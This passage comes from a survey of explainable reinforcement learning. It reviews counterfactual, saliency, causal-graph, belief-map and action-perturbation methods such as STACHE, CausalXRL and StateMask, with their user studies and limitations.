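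In the other study, 199 participants imagined themselves either as passengers with no control or as drivers who could take over. Each participant watched eight clips, each with one explanation, and rated how the explanation affected their trust and understanding and whether it was needed. The two groups differed reliably only on explanations that cited future states (p = 0.005). Ratings of trust and understanding had a correlation of 0.68. The driver group also said whether they would take control after each explanation. They chose to do so least often after explanations based on state features and, it seems, most often after those based on rewards. All these results are self-reports from people watching simple animations.

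### The smallest change that would alter the action

Another way to answer "why not that?" is to show the nearest situation in which the agent would have acted differently. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) finds it with an exact search. The distance between two situations is the sum of the differences in their numerical features, such as coordinates, plus 1 for each categorical feature, such as colour, that differs. The search starts from the actual situation and tries those one step away, then those two steps away, and so on, continuing outward only from situations where the action stays the same. It cannot miss the nearest change, because every closer situation leads to the original action by definition.

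The search finds the nearest situations with a different action and the connected region in which the action stays the same. For the robot with the door open and the battery full, the nearest situation with a different action is one step away, and the region contains two situations, which differ only in the lamp. With the door closed and the battery low, the nearest is two steps away, and the region contains six situations.

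Elashkin and Grumberg tried this on a simulated taxi. When a trained taxi was at the passenger's location, the region for "pick up" contained three situations, which differed only in the destination. Moving the taxi one square or moving the passenger changed the action, as it should. For one driving decision, the region contained one situation halfway through training, when the taxi was heading the wrong way, and 125 at the end. Good training shrank some regions and enlarged others, so a region's size does not show whether a decision is sound.

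That matters for their second test, in which an agent crossed an empty room. In one place the region for "move forward" contained only two situations, which they took as a sign of a fragile policy. But an empty room offers several routes of the same length, and the agent may be able to switch between them without taking any more steps. To find out, one would have to let the agent continue from the altered situations.

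### Altered images

Exact search is impractical when the agent's input is a video game screen, because changing one pixel at a time rarely produces a meaningful picture. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) uses neural networks to generate the altered screen instead. An encoder learns to summarise the screen while leaving out whatever reveals the agent's action, and a generator learns to rebuild the screen from this summary and the agent's action probabilities. To produce a screen for a different action, the program moves the agent's internal representation towards one that favours that action, then gives the generator the resulting probabilities and the original summary. In one Space Invaders example, an enemy disappears from the screen and the agent moves right instead of moving left and shooting.

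People with no training in machine learning were better at spotting a flawed agent with these images than with no explanation or with the most similar real screen on which the agent had acted differently. But the method needs access to the agent's internal layers, and a drawn image is unconfirmed until someone gives it to the agent and checks the action.

*GANterfactual-RL* (2023) removes the need for access to the agent's internals. It treats all the screens on which the agent takes a given action as one style, and learns to translate screens from one style to another. It changed the agent's action more often than the earlier method did, while altering less of the image. It also improved users' understanding of different agents' strategies. Users were still dissatisfied with the explanations, possibly because some images contained unnatural marks. The images also did not help users judge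 how far to trust each agent.

Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, applied the method to a more practical task, in which the agent moved bicycles between five stations and received 38 features. They adapted the method to numerical data and compared it with three versions of RACCER, which looks for altered situations by trying other sequences of actions. They selected 100 situations in which the choice of action mattered most.

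| Method | Source of the altered situation | Time per explanation | Features changed | Passed the realism check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | A trained generator | under 0.001 s | 69% | 82% |
| RACCER | Tree search over future actions | 191 s | 31% | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | Evolutionary search over future actions | 35 s | 57% | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | Evolutionary search over past actions | 71 s | 59% | 100% |

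All four methods found an altered situation in 99% of cases. The generator was by far the fastest once trained, but training it took more than half a day. The realism check covered only three rules about station capacity, such as no station holding more bicycles than it has room for, so even the 82% of situations that passed may include some that are impossible for other reasons.

A bigger problem for causal explanation is that even the best method changed about 12 of the 38 features. The result shows a situation in which the agent would act differently, but not which of the changes were responsible. One could restore the original values one at a time and keep only the changes needed to produce the new action. This would bring the answer closer to an actual cause, though some intermediate combinations of features might be unrealistic.

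### Testing what heat maps seem to show

Saliency maps appear to avoid the search by highlighting the important parts of the screen. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers had used these maps and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers. Only three of the claims had any further experimental support.

They then tested three of their own claims by changing the game itself and letting it redraw the screen. One claim was about Breakout, where players knock out bricks with a ball and can open a tunnel to the bricks at the top. The heat map was bright around the tunnel, suggesting that the agent had learned to aim there. When the researchers moved or mirrored the brick pattern, the bright area did not reliably follow the tunnel, which undermines the heat map as evidence. The agent may still aim at tunnels, because the test measured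 the map and not the agent's shots.

The test in Amidar, a maze game, measured both. In the heat maps, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's figure. The researchers froze the score, counted it down, reset it from time to time or replaced it with random numbers. The agent did worse to varying degrees, and clearly worse with random or reset scores, but the heat maps stayed much the same. Changes in brightness correlated only weakly with changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27). So the score influenced the agent, but the heat maps could not show how much. In a third test, enemies near the player seemed brighter than distant ones, but the researchers measured almost no relationship between distance and brightness.

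Atrey and colleagues concluded that heat maps can suggest hypotheses but cannot confirm them. They tested one type of agent in two games, so the exact numbers may not hold for other agents or games, but other evidence supports their conclusion. Olson and colleagues cite a 2018 finding that randomizing a network's weights does not change the maps some saliency techniques produce. Delfosse and colleagues' Pong agents, whose heat maps looked sensible, also support the conclusion.

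### Changing the environment

Atrey and colleagues changed the game instead of the pixels, as Déletang and colleagues did to separate the effect of the floor from that of the pill in their maze. Changing the game can also reveal causes that no edit to the current screen would show. In another maze used by Déletang and colleagues, a patch of grass or sand at the start indicates which end holds the reward, and the agent sees only one square around itself. They trained one agent with an internal memory and one without. Both reached the correct end in at least 97% of runs, which is surprising for the agent without memory because it cannot remember the patch.

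Midway through a run, the researchers pushed each agent to the opposite wall. The agent with memory still reached the correct end with probability 0.996. For the other agent, the probability fell to 0.107 after one type of patch and 0.004 after the other, because it had been walking along the wall on the correct side and using its position as a reminder. When an agent has memory, a method that edits only the present screen will miss causes from earlier in the episode.

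A third experiment involved a key and a door with a reward behind it. Two agents each collected the reward in about 98 to 99% of runs. When the researchers closed the door, both picked up the key almost every time. When they opened it, one agent took the key in 51% of runs and the other in 99.6%. The second agent, which had trained only with closed doors, fetched the key regardless of whether the door was open.

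These experiments give clear answers because somebody thought of the right change to make. Déletang and colleagues acknowledge that the misleading floor was easy to spot by eye, that visual inspection will not work in general, and that they do not know how to automate the search for hypotheses.

### Situations that cannot occur

Many of these methods create situations that the agent could never meet. Elashkin and Grumberg state that their search does not check whether the agent could reach the altered situation, and MeanRESP also tries every combination of values. Atrey and colleagues similarly criticize heat maps, which are often made by blurring or masking parts of the screen in ways that never occur in the game.

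Changing one input while holding the others fixed can show whether the network uses that input, but it can miss effects that the measured quantity has through other inputs. Suppose the robot receives both a battery percentage and a low-battery warning, and its network uses only the warning. Changing the percentage from 80 to 5 while leaving the warning off has no effect, so the percentage scores 0. That score is correct for the network, but an owner would be wrong to conclude that the charge is irrelevant, because draining the real battery would trigger the warning and change the route. If the network used both readings, the result would be harder to interpret, because the network would never have trained on a 5% charge without a warning and its response might be arbitrary.

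Making the change in a simulator solves much of this, since the simulator updates everything that depends on the change. But this can also change too much. In Atrey and colleagues' example, moving the player also alters its distance to every enemy. Without a suitable simulator, one can use only real situations from the logs, which tend to differ from the original in many ways. Rules such as the station capacities can remove impossible results, but an expert has to write them. RACCER needs no such rules because it considers only reachable situations, but this takes time and changes many features at once.

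A filter can also be too strict. Déletang and colleagues exposed the floor-following agent by testing it in mazes that were possible but unfamiliar to it. A filter that rejected every situation missing from the training data would have excluded those mazes and left the fault undiscovered.

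## Learning a causal graph of what the agent's actions bring about

Editing a situation can show that the delivery robot took the short route because the door was open, but not what the robot stood to gain. To explain that, we have to describe what the action brings about. One line of work does this using a causal graph of the task.

### Arrows labelled with actions

Madumal and colleagues call their structural causal model an action influence model. It gives each variable a separate equation for every action that affects it, rather than a single equation, because a variable can have different causes under different actions. The delivery robot's return would have one equation for "short route", where its causes are the door and the battery, and another for "long route", where it is 3 regardless of their state.

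Their main example is a simplified version of StarCraft II with nine variables and four actions: building supply depots, building barracks, training marines and attacking. The number of allied units depends on the depots and barracks only when the agent trains marines, so the arrows from both are labelled with that action. The arrows end at the reward variables, the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed.

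People draw the causal graph's arrows by hand, and a program learns the equations. The program stores each step of the agent's training as a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation, then fits regression models to random batches of these steps. A step in which the agent built a supply depot updates only the equations for that action.

To answer a "why" question, the program starts at the variable that the action changes and follows the arrows to the rewards. The whole path is the complete explanation. For a shorter answer, the program keeps only the first variable, the rewards and the variables just before the rewards.

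To answer a "why not" question, the program follows two paths, one for each action. Suppose the agent has one supply depot and two barracks, and it builds a depot rather than more barracks. The program uses the equations to estimate the conditions that would favour barracks, which here include having three depots. It then keeps only the difference, which is that the agent has one depot instead of three. The sentence template leaves these numbers out, so the user learns that the agent needs more depots but not how many would have favoured barracks.

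Madumal and colleagues checked their equations by using them to predict the agent's next action. The program picks the action whose equation predicts the largest change, on the assumption that a well-trained agent does whatever has the most impact. With the best of three regression methods, accuracy was 94.7% in StarCraft II and 86.0% in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart. It was 74.2% for a taxi, 72.1% for a lunar lander, 69.7% for a car climbing a hill and 56.9% for a two-legged walker, whose continuous actions the model cannot handle properly. These predictions depend heavily on the assumption about impact, since the equations contain nothing about how the agent chooses.

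### The StarCraft II study

The team then tested the explanations on 120 people in four groups of 30. One group saw only video of the agent playing. Another also received sentences in the style of Khan and colleagues, which named a variable that the action was likely to increase. The third received causal explanations, and the fourth received causal explanations from a more detailed graph. After five clips, everyone predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned 0.

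| Group | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal explanations | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal explanations | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| Video only | 8.53 |

The causal group did significantly better than the video group (p = 0.006) and the relevant-variable group (p = 0.034). The detailed version did not differ significantly from any other group. Someone who always answered "I don't know" would have scored 8, so people with no explanation had learned almost nothing that helped them predict the agent.

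Participants also rated the causal explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the relevant-variable ones, but the difference in their ratings for understanding was not significant. The explanations had no significant effect on trust, as measured by participants' confidence in the agent and their ratings of its predictability, reliability and safety. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may take more interaction to develop, or that their agent was not a trustworthy player.

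It is less clear whether the causal group learned about this agent or about the game. Each answer came with a drawing of part of the graph, which is also a partial guide to the rules of StarCraft II. Someone who knows what actions lead to in the game can predict what many competent players will do without understanding this agent in particular. Participants' experience with the game did not correlate with their scores, which is some evidence against the possibility that the group learned only about the game, although the simplified scenario differed from the standard game.

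### What an action makes possible

The same team's follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), started from how people explain such agents. Thirty people wrote 240 explanations of an agent's play. They most often mentioned the agent's actions and features of the game, followed by something the agent would do later, as in "it builds barracks so that it can train soldiers." Psychologists call this pattern an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C.

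To report such chains, the team trained a small recurrent neural network, which is suited to sequences, on the agent's past play to predict the later action that depends most on the current one. For the question of why the agent trained marines instead of building barracks, the original system's explanation is that training marines gives the agent more units, with the goal of destroying the enemy. The new explanation adds that the army is below its optimal size of 18 and that training marines makes an attack possible.

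The team also acknowledged that the equations in an action influence model show why an action is a good idea, not why the agent chose it, so the new program fits a surrogate decision tree to the agent's recorded choices. The tree has only as many end points as there are actions, which keeps it readable. For a "why not" question, the program moves a value just past one of the tree's thresholds and checks whether the tree then predicts the foil. In one example, it lowers the number of barracks from 3 to 1.99.

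The tree predicted the agent's actions better than the equations did in all six tasks. The gain was large in CartPole (96.8% against 86.0%) and negligible for the lunar lander (72.8% against 72.1%).

However, the program reports only the tree variables that also lie on the action's path in the hand-drawn graph, to exclude causally irrelevant ones. This filter can remove the real reason for an action. For example, a tree fitted to a delivery robot that reads the lamp would split on the lamp. The lamp does not affect the return from either route, so it would not be on the path, and the program would delete the one variable that reveals the robot's fault.

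In a study of 90 people, the distal explanations helped mainly in one of three scenarios, in which participants worked with the agent to build a series of structures. Participants chose correctly 81% of the time with distal explanations, against 50% with the original causal explanations and 46% with none. In a battle and a rescue mission, participants did better with distal explanations than with none, but not significantly better than with the original ones (60% against 50%, and 80% against 71%). The collaborative scenario also differed in that participants were asked what they themselves would do next, not what the agent would do, and knowing what an action makes possible is especially useful for answering that.

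### Finding the arrows from data

Saulières names the hand-crafted graph as the shortcoming of this work, and the team itself expected drawing graphs to become infeasible in larger tasks. Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, removed that requirement. Their program takes the state variables and actions at one step as inputs, and the state variables at the next step as outputs, along with outcomes such as a crash. For each input $u_i$ and output $v_j$, it draws an arrow if the two remain statistically dependent once all the other inputs $u_{-i}$ are known:

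$$u_i \to v_j \quad \text{if and only if} \quad u_i \not\perp v_j \mid u_{-i}$$

The program has to take the other inputs into account because an agent's actions depend on its situation. If an agent keeps building supply depots as a game goes on, the game clock predicts the number of depots. But once the program accounts for the current number and the agent's action, the clock doesn't improve the prediction, so the program draws no arrow from it.

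The resulting graph covers all actions at once. To find out which arrows matter for a particular action, the program trains a neural network to predict each output from its causes, giving each cause a weight:

$$\alpha_i^j = \frac{\exp(k_i^\top q^j)}{1 + \sum_{i'} \exp(k_{i'}^\top q^j)}$$

Here $k_i$ is a learned list of numbers for state variable $i$, and the network computes $q^j$ from the action. The sum runs over the state variables that cause output $j$, and the 1 leaves a share of the weight for the action itself. The weights depend only on the action, so dropping the arrows whose weight falls below a threshold gives an action influence model for that action. This also works for continuous actions, such as a lander's throttle.

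Yu and colleagues tested the two stages on an artificial task with five variables, four actions and a known correct graph. Their method correctly identified 99.3% of the dependencies. Splitting the data by action and finding a separate graph for each gave 97.0%, and using the weights alone, with every arrow allowed, gave 90.0%. In a StarCraft II task, the weights alone attributed a rise in the number of supply depots to the clock, which had a weight of about 0.78.

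To explain a decision, the program simulates the next few steps, repeats the graph for each step and traces every path from the action to a reward. In the StarCraft II task, the agent earns 1 for each new marine. The program explained a decision to build supply depots by showing that the number of depots rose from 7 to 11, the number of barracks then rose from 1 to 3 and later to 6, and after four steps there were 6 marines instead of none.

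Yu and colleagues conclude that the agent built depots to gain permission for barracks and to supply marines. But the game requires only one depot before a player can build barracks, and this agent already had seven. So although the arrow from depots to barracks is correct for the game in general, permission was not the reason for this decision. The agent might still have built the depots to supply marines. A second simulation, in which the agent builds something else, would help test this, and Yu and colleagues define such a comparison for "why not" questions.

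Missing arrows in the graph are also hard to interpret. The program found no arrow from workers to money, although workers collect the money. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the agent trying too few games with many workers. For the lunar lander, the program found no cause of coming to rest, and they conclude that resting was not an important consideration in the policy. That does not follow, because the program could also find no cause if the lander always came to rest in much the same way.

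Yu and colleagues' causal model is accurate enough both to explain an agent and to train one. In four tasks, agents that practised partly in simulations from the model learned almost as well as agents that used denser, unreadable models. Yu and colleagues argue that explanations are more faithful to the agent when they come from the model used to train it. The model and the agent are more closely connected than in earlier work, but the policy is still a separate neural network that doesn't use the graph when it acts.

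### From single actions to strategy

Labelling arrows with actions works less well when an agent controls many units at once. In MicroRTS, the strategy game that Zhang and colleagues studied, an arrow from attacking units to the enemy's base would merely record what attacking units are for. Their program, CausalXRL, therefore leaves actions off the arrows and looks for effects among the numbers of each type of unit on both sides. It works as follows:

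1. Replay many episodes and record the unit counts whenever they change.
2. For each ordered pair of counts, fit a model that predicts the change in one from the current value of the other and of everything else on the list. The model, called BART, adds up many small regression trees and gives a range of plausible estimates.
3. Set the supposed cause to 1, then to 0, and subtract the second prediction from the first. The counts are on a standard scale, so 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it.
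4. Draw an arrow if the middle 95% of the estimates all lie on the same side of zero.

This produces a global graph, which summarises the agent's play across all episodes. For a single moment, the program applies the same fitted models to the current counts and draws a local graph, whose arrows also show the size and direction of each effect.

Zhang and colleagues tested how well the local graphs predict an agent's actions in four tasks. They also timed the search for the global graph against PC and FCI, two standard algorithms based on independence tests.

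| Task | Variables | Accuracy: linear model | Accuracy: decision tree | Accuracy: CausalXRL | Time: PC | Time: FCI | Time: CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 1.7 s | 0.8 s | 0.1 s |
| LunarLander | 8 | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% | 12.6 s | 5.1 s | 0.3 s |
| PongDuel | 12 | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% | 23.2 s | 8.7 s | 0.5 s |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% | 20.9 s | 7.4 s | 0.5 s |

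CausalXRL was 2 to 6 percentage points more accurate than a plain decision tree in three of the four tasks, but less accurate in CartPole, the simplest. The gains may not come from the causal graph, because CausalXRL makes its predictions with BART, which is more powerful than a single tree. A fairer test would have included BART without the graph. The test also left out situations in which the program had found no cause for the action. It added the agent's action to the graph as a variable, whereas the strategy graphs for MicroRTS contain only unit counts, so the accuracy figures do not directly apply to them.

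CausalXRL was clearly faster than PC and FCI, though all three finished in under half a minute. Zhang and colleagues did not time it against Yu and colleagues' method, which needs only one independence test per pair of variables and so avoids the long search that makes PC slow.

### Eight experts and a feedback loop

Zhang and colleagues also showed the graphs to eight people with at least seven years' experience of strategy games. In a prediction task, the experts gave 8 correct answers out of 8 with a local graph. Without one, they could look back at earlier moments and see SHAP values, and they gave 4 correct answers out of 8. On a scale from 1 to 5, the local graphs averaged 4.63 for understanding and between 4.00 and 4.75 on three questions about trust. The global graph averaged 4.50 for understanding but only 3.75 for sufficient detail, because its arrows do not show the size or direction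 of effects.

Zhang and colleagues call these results exploratory, which is fair given so few answers. One of their two sample questions was which of the agent's units would be affected first if the enemy built more Heavy units. This question is about the course of the game, and the graph on the screen showed such effects directly.

One expert was confused by two arrows showing that the agent's own Ranged and Heavy units each had a negative effect on the other. This looked like a contradiction until the experimenter explained that it was a trade-off in production. Such loops can arise because CausalXRL uses current counts to predict later changes, and having more Ranged units now can mean fewer new Heavy units, and vice versa. The graph leaves out the time between cause and effect, so the two arrows seem to apply at once. The number on an arrow also covers only the first round of the loop,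 so a reader would have to follow both arrows repeatedly to predict the effect of extra Ranged units over many steps. Yu and colleagues avoid loops by drawing every arrow from one step to the next, but their pictures become much larger as the number of steps grows.

The loop was also fragile, since both of its arrows disappeared when Zhang and colleagues required 99% of the estimates to agree instead of 95%. Raising the threshold from 90% to the usual 95% removed five other arrows, including the one from the enemy's barracks to the enemy's Heavy units. Under the game's rules, players can produce Heavy units only at barracks, so the usual threshold missed a real cause.

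### Causes in the game and reasons in the agent

All these graphs come from logs, so they can contain false arrows if a common cause is missing from the list of variables. Zhang and colleagues assume that no common cause is missing. They added elapsed time to their list because events at the same stage of a game otherwise seem to cause one another, but they left it out of the local graphs that users see. Other common causes may still be missing. For example, building any unit uses resources, but a player's stock of resources is not itself a count of units, so two types of unit might increase together only because the player has plenty of resources.

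They checked one arrow by intervening in a simulation. The local graph implied that building more Heavy units would leave the enemy with fewer, so they had the agent build more, and one of the new units later destroyed an enemy Heavy unit. This agrees with the graph, but a single run does not show how often the enemy would have lost that unit anyway. Repeating the simulation many times with and without the extra units would give a proper estimate of the effect.

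Even a correct graph of the environment can leave the agent's reasons unexplained. Yu and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that the causes of each next-step variable are the same whatever policy produced the data. This is useful for modeling a game, since data from two very different players should yield the same rules. But the graph alone cannot show whether a robot reads the door or the lamp. The policy affects the explanation only through the program's simulated steps, which show what the agent will do but not which features led it to do so.

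CausalXRL's graphs depend on the policy, but also on the game's rules and the opponent. The arrow from Heavy to Ranged units might reflect the agent's preferences, or only that both types require resources and come from the same barracks. Arrows between enemy units partly describe the opponent, a separate program that won a MicroRTS competition in 2020.

In their paper, Zhang and colleagues describe the graphs as readable surrogates for the policy's behaviour in the recorded games, and not as an attempt "to recover the agent's internal reasoning or neural computations". They are less careful in their summary for general readers on the conference website, where they write that the graphs reveal "the reasons behind specific decisions". The method supports only the description in the paper.

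### Recording what the agent expects

Another approach is to record the consequences that the agent learned to expect, which may differ from the real ones. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, do this for agents that learn the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action. In the common method called Q-learning, each new experience moves the value a little towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action $a^*$:

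$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma\, Q(s',a^*) - Q(s,a)\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. Yau and colleagues keep a second table $H$, the belief map, and update it at the same moments and in the same way:

$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(1_{s,a} + \gamma\, H(s',a^*) - H(s,a)\big)$$

The only change is that $1_{s,a}$, a marker for the situation and action just visited, replaces the reward. $H(s,a)$ is therefore a map of the expected discounted number of future visits to each situation and action after the agent takes $a$ in $s$, as estimated from its experience.

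If both tables start at zero and the reward depends only on the situation and action, multiplying the expected visits by their rewards and summing the results gives exactly $Q(s,a)$. This is true at the start because both sides are zero, and each matching update keeps it true. The map therefore shows which expected events make up the value the agent acts on.

The map can reveal mistakes that a simulation of the agent's future would miss. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent well and another on a small, fixed set of past hands. The second agent tended to stop drawing cards too early because, as its belief map showed, it overestimated how often another card would take it over 21. Simulating its play would have shown the real risk, not the exaggerated estimate behind its decisions.

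Yau and colleagues also argue that nobody can recover these expectations after training. In their example, an agent can take either of two paths, each leading to a reward of 2. Both first steps have a value of 2, so the value of the starting point does not reveal which path the agent expects to follow. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point with a drone that can collect four coins worth 1 each or, on another path, a treasure worth 4. With a discount factor of 0.95, the coins are worth 3.52 in total and the treasure 3.26. These totals do not show that one path gives a small reward at every step and the other gives the whole reward at the end.

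The proof shows only that the values alone are not enough, which is weaker than Yau and colleagues' conclusion that no after-the-fact method can work. An analyst who can also run the policy can see which of the two paths it takes. But unless somebody kept the training data, the analyst cannot recover the particular mixture of experiences that produced a value, such as the blackjack agent's unlucky hands.

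Someone must also decide to keep belief maps before training starts, and the maps grow quickly. In a taxi task with 500 situations and six actions, a full set contains 3,000 maps with 3,000 entries each. For larger tasks, neural networks can estimate the maps, but the maps then no longer exactly match the agent's values because the networks start from random numbers. Yau and colleagues warn that this mismatch could lead someone to attribute the wrong intention to an agent. They recommend the method mainly for small problems that are easy to picture.

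Towers and colleagues note that nobody has shown the method to scale to complex tasks, and they record less to handle video games. Their network predicts each of the next several rewards separately and the total of all later rewards. They take an agent that has already learned an Atari game and train a new one to imitate it and make these predictions. In Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pacman, the new agents scored nearly as well as the originals. However, the predictions come from the new agent and may differ from the original's expectations.

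Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, leave the trained policy as it is. From recorded steps, their program learns the average outcome $h$ steps after an action if the agent follows its policy from then on:

$$O_h^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[o(s_h, a_h, s_{h+1}) \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a,\ \pi\big]$$

The outcome $o$ can be a reward or an event, such as a crash. Comparing the results for the fact and the foil shows when their consequences begin to differ. These are the policy's actual consequences. For the overcautious blackjack agent, the program would report the true risk of drawing another card, and the agent's decision to stop would look like an unexplained mistake.

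## Disturbing the agent's actions to explain success and failure

One can find out which actions an agent's success depends on by making the agent act differently and seeing how the return changes. Predicting what follows from the policy does not show this. Several methods change the agent's actions over thousands of episodes, so their results describe the policy in general rather than a single run.

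The results depend on what the agent does instead. The delivery robot has only two routes, so we can easily work out what each replacement would cost:

| Situation | Share of trips | Cost of always going long there | Cost of always going short there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door open, battery full | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Door open, battery low | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Door closed | 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 |

The losses are averages over all trips. If the replacement is the long route, the only decision that matters is going short when the door is open and the battery is full. If the replacement is the short route, that decision does not matter, and the most important one is going long when the door is closed. Going short on a low battery is the worst single mistake, with a loss of 5, but it is rare and so adds little to the average.

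### Ranking decisions

Software testers can look for a bug by running many tests and finding the lines of code that run more often in failing tests than in passing ones. Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Policy Decisions*, apply this idea to policies:

1. Choose a default action, such as repeating the previous action, and a condition for success, such as a return above some number.
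2. Run the agent many times. When it reaches a new state, replace its action with the default with a fixed probability, called the mutation rate. If it comes back to that state in the same run, make the same choice again.
3. For each state, count how many successful and failed runs kept the agent's own action there, and how many used the default.
4. Turn the counts into a score and rank the states.

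One of their four scoring formulas, adapted to agents, is

$$\text{score} = \frac{k_s/n_s}{k_s/n_s + k_f/n_f}$$

where $n_s$ and $n_f$ are the numbers of successful and failed runs that visited the state, and $k_s$ and $k_f$ are the numbers of those that kept the agent's own action. (Testers use it with success and failure exchanged, because they are looking for the cause of a failure.) Suppose the agent keeps its own action in 50 runs, of which 40 succeed, and takes the default in another 50, of which 15 succeed. Its own action then appears in 40 of 55 successes and 10 of 45 failures, which gives a score of 0.77. A decision that makes no difference scores 0.5.

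To test the ranking, Pouget and colleagues built simplified agents that follow the original policy only in the top-ranked states and repeat their previous action everywhere else. They measured how many states an agent needed to achieve 90% of the original policy's return.

| Task | States needed, their ranking | States needed, random ranking | Steps on the original policy, their ranking | Steps on the original policy, random ranking |
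|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 31% | 65% | 22% | 69% |
| MiniGrid (a maze) | 49% | 99% | 76% | 98% |
| Pong | 21% | 79% | 42% | 78% |
| Breakout | 10% | 100% | 54% | 99% |
| Space Invaders | 30% | 100% | 93% | 100% |

The ranking is clearly informative, but the share of states in which the simplified agent follows the original policy makes the agents look simpler than they are, because a few states can take up most of an episode. In 13 of the 17 Atari games where the method worked, the simplified agent still followed the original policy on at least 84% of steps. In six other games, it never recovered 90% of the return because the test runs had missed too many states, even though the program treated screens as the same state if they matched after shrinking to 18 by 14 pixels.

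In CartPole, the most important decisions came when the pole was close to falling, although it spent most of its time near the centre. A poor policy and a good one agreed on 80% of actions in the top tenth of states ranked by importance. This suggests that the agent learns to make the most important decisions correctly first, and that the two policies differ mostly in lower-ranked states.

### Finding the steps where the agent could act at random

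Another approach finds the important steps from logs, without disturbing the agent. In *EDGE* (2021), Guo, Wu and colleagues fit a model that predicts an episode's final reward from its states and actions. A recurrent network encodes each step, and a Gaussian process (a statistical model based on similarities between data points) relates similar steps and similar episodes. A linear formula then predicts the reward, and its weights serve as importance scores for the time steps.

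These weights show what predicts the reward, which may not be what causes it. In a lost game of Pong, EDGE highlighted the last few steps, when the agent missed the ball. But if the agent was already out of position, the mistake that lost the game came earlier.

Guo and colleagues test their explanations by intervening on the agent's actions. They replay an episode up to the longest unbroken run of important steps, make the agent act at random during that run, and then let the policy finish. If the run is a share $p_l$ of the episode and the random actions change the reward by a share $p_d$ of the largest possible change, the score is $\log p_l - \log p_d$. Lower is better, because a good explanation picks out a short run with a large effect. For example, if the run is 5% of the episode and the random actions change the reward by half the maximum, the score is $\log 0.1$, or about −2.3.

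Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, use random actions to find the important steps in the first place. They train a second network, the mask, that watches the agent and decides at each step whether to let it act:

$$\text{action taken} = \begin{cases} \text{the agent's own action} & \text{if the mask outputs } 0 \\ \text{a random different action} & \text{if the mask outputs } 1 \end{cases}$$

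The agent's policy stays fixed while the mask learns, by reinforcement learning, to minimise $|\eta(\pi) - \eta(\bar\pi)|$, the gap between the expected return with the mask, $\eta(\pi)$, and without it, $\eta(\bar\pi)$. A mask that never interfered would achieve this, so training also encourages it to randomise as many steps as possible. The steps it leaves alone are the important ones. In Pong, these are when the ball is approaching the agent's paddle.

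Across ten games, the masked agents' returns differed from the originals' by 5.2% on average and 15% at most. The team then made agents act at random on the 10% of steps that each method ranked highest. In Pong, the agent's win rate fell by 85 percentage points with StateMask's ranking and 63 with EDGE's. In Connect 4, it fell by 35 points with StateMask's and 33 with EDGE's. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, where a runner tries to get past a blocker, it fell by 36 points with StateMask's and 3 with EDGE's.

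The last figure for EDGE is surprising because Guo and colleagues had reported a fall of 35 points in the same game. They attacked the 30 steps that were most often important across episodes, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the gap shows how much such results depend on the test. Neither paper's main comparison includes an attack on randomly chosen steps, which would show how much of the damage is due to the ranking.

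StateMask can miss important decisions. If a random action at one step would lose 2 points and a random action at another would gain 2, randomising both leaves the return unchanged, and both steps look unimportant. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Backup opportunities cause a similar one. If a robot passes two chargers and needs only one, the mask can randomise its behaviour at either charger but not at both, so it may arbitrarily mark one stop as critical and the other as irrelevant.

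Knowing the critical steps also helps to improve an agent. Cheng and colleagues replayed episodes up to those steps and continued training from there, which raised win rates by 0.5 to 2.4 points in the four games they highlight. *RICE* (2024) builds on this by starting some training episodes from critical states and others from the usual starting points, so that the agent explores beyond the places where it had stopped improving. *MAGIC-MASK* extends the approach to several agents that share information about masked states, and names heavy computation and limited exploration as weaknesses of StateMask. When nobody can control the actions, *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) predicts returns from video and looks for the frames on which the prediction depends. Like EDGE, it finds predictors of the return.

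### Switching to another policy

Comparing a policy with random actions is of little help to someone choosing between two working policies. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Policy Comparison*, Lee (2022) runs the agent's policy until the agent first reaches a chosen state $s^*$. The agent then either continues with its own policy or switches permanently to a baseline policy. The most important state is the one where this choice changes the return most.

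Like Khan and colleagues' explanations, the calculation breaks a policy's value down into expected discounted visits to each state, $K(s)$, times the reward for entering it, $R(s)$. Lee splits the visits into those before reaching $s^*$, written $L$, and those afterwards, written $M$, so that $K = L + M$. Both alternatives share the same $L$, which cancels out and leaves

$$\text{effect of staying} = \sum_s R(s)\,\big(M_{\text{stay}}(s) - M_{\text{switch}}(s)\big)$$

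The program computes $L$ and $M$ with simple repeated updates, without simulating any episodes. However, it needs the task's exact transition probabilities and a separate calculation for every candidate state. Lee demonstrated the program on a grid world and blackjack.

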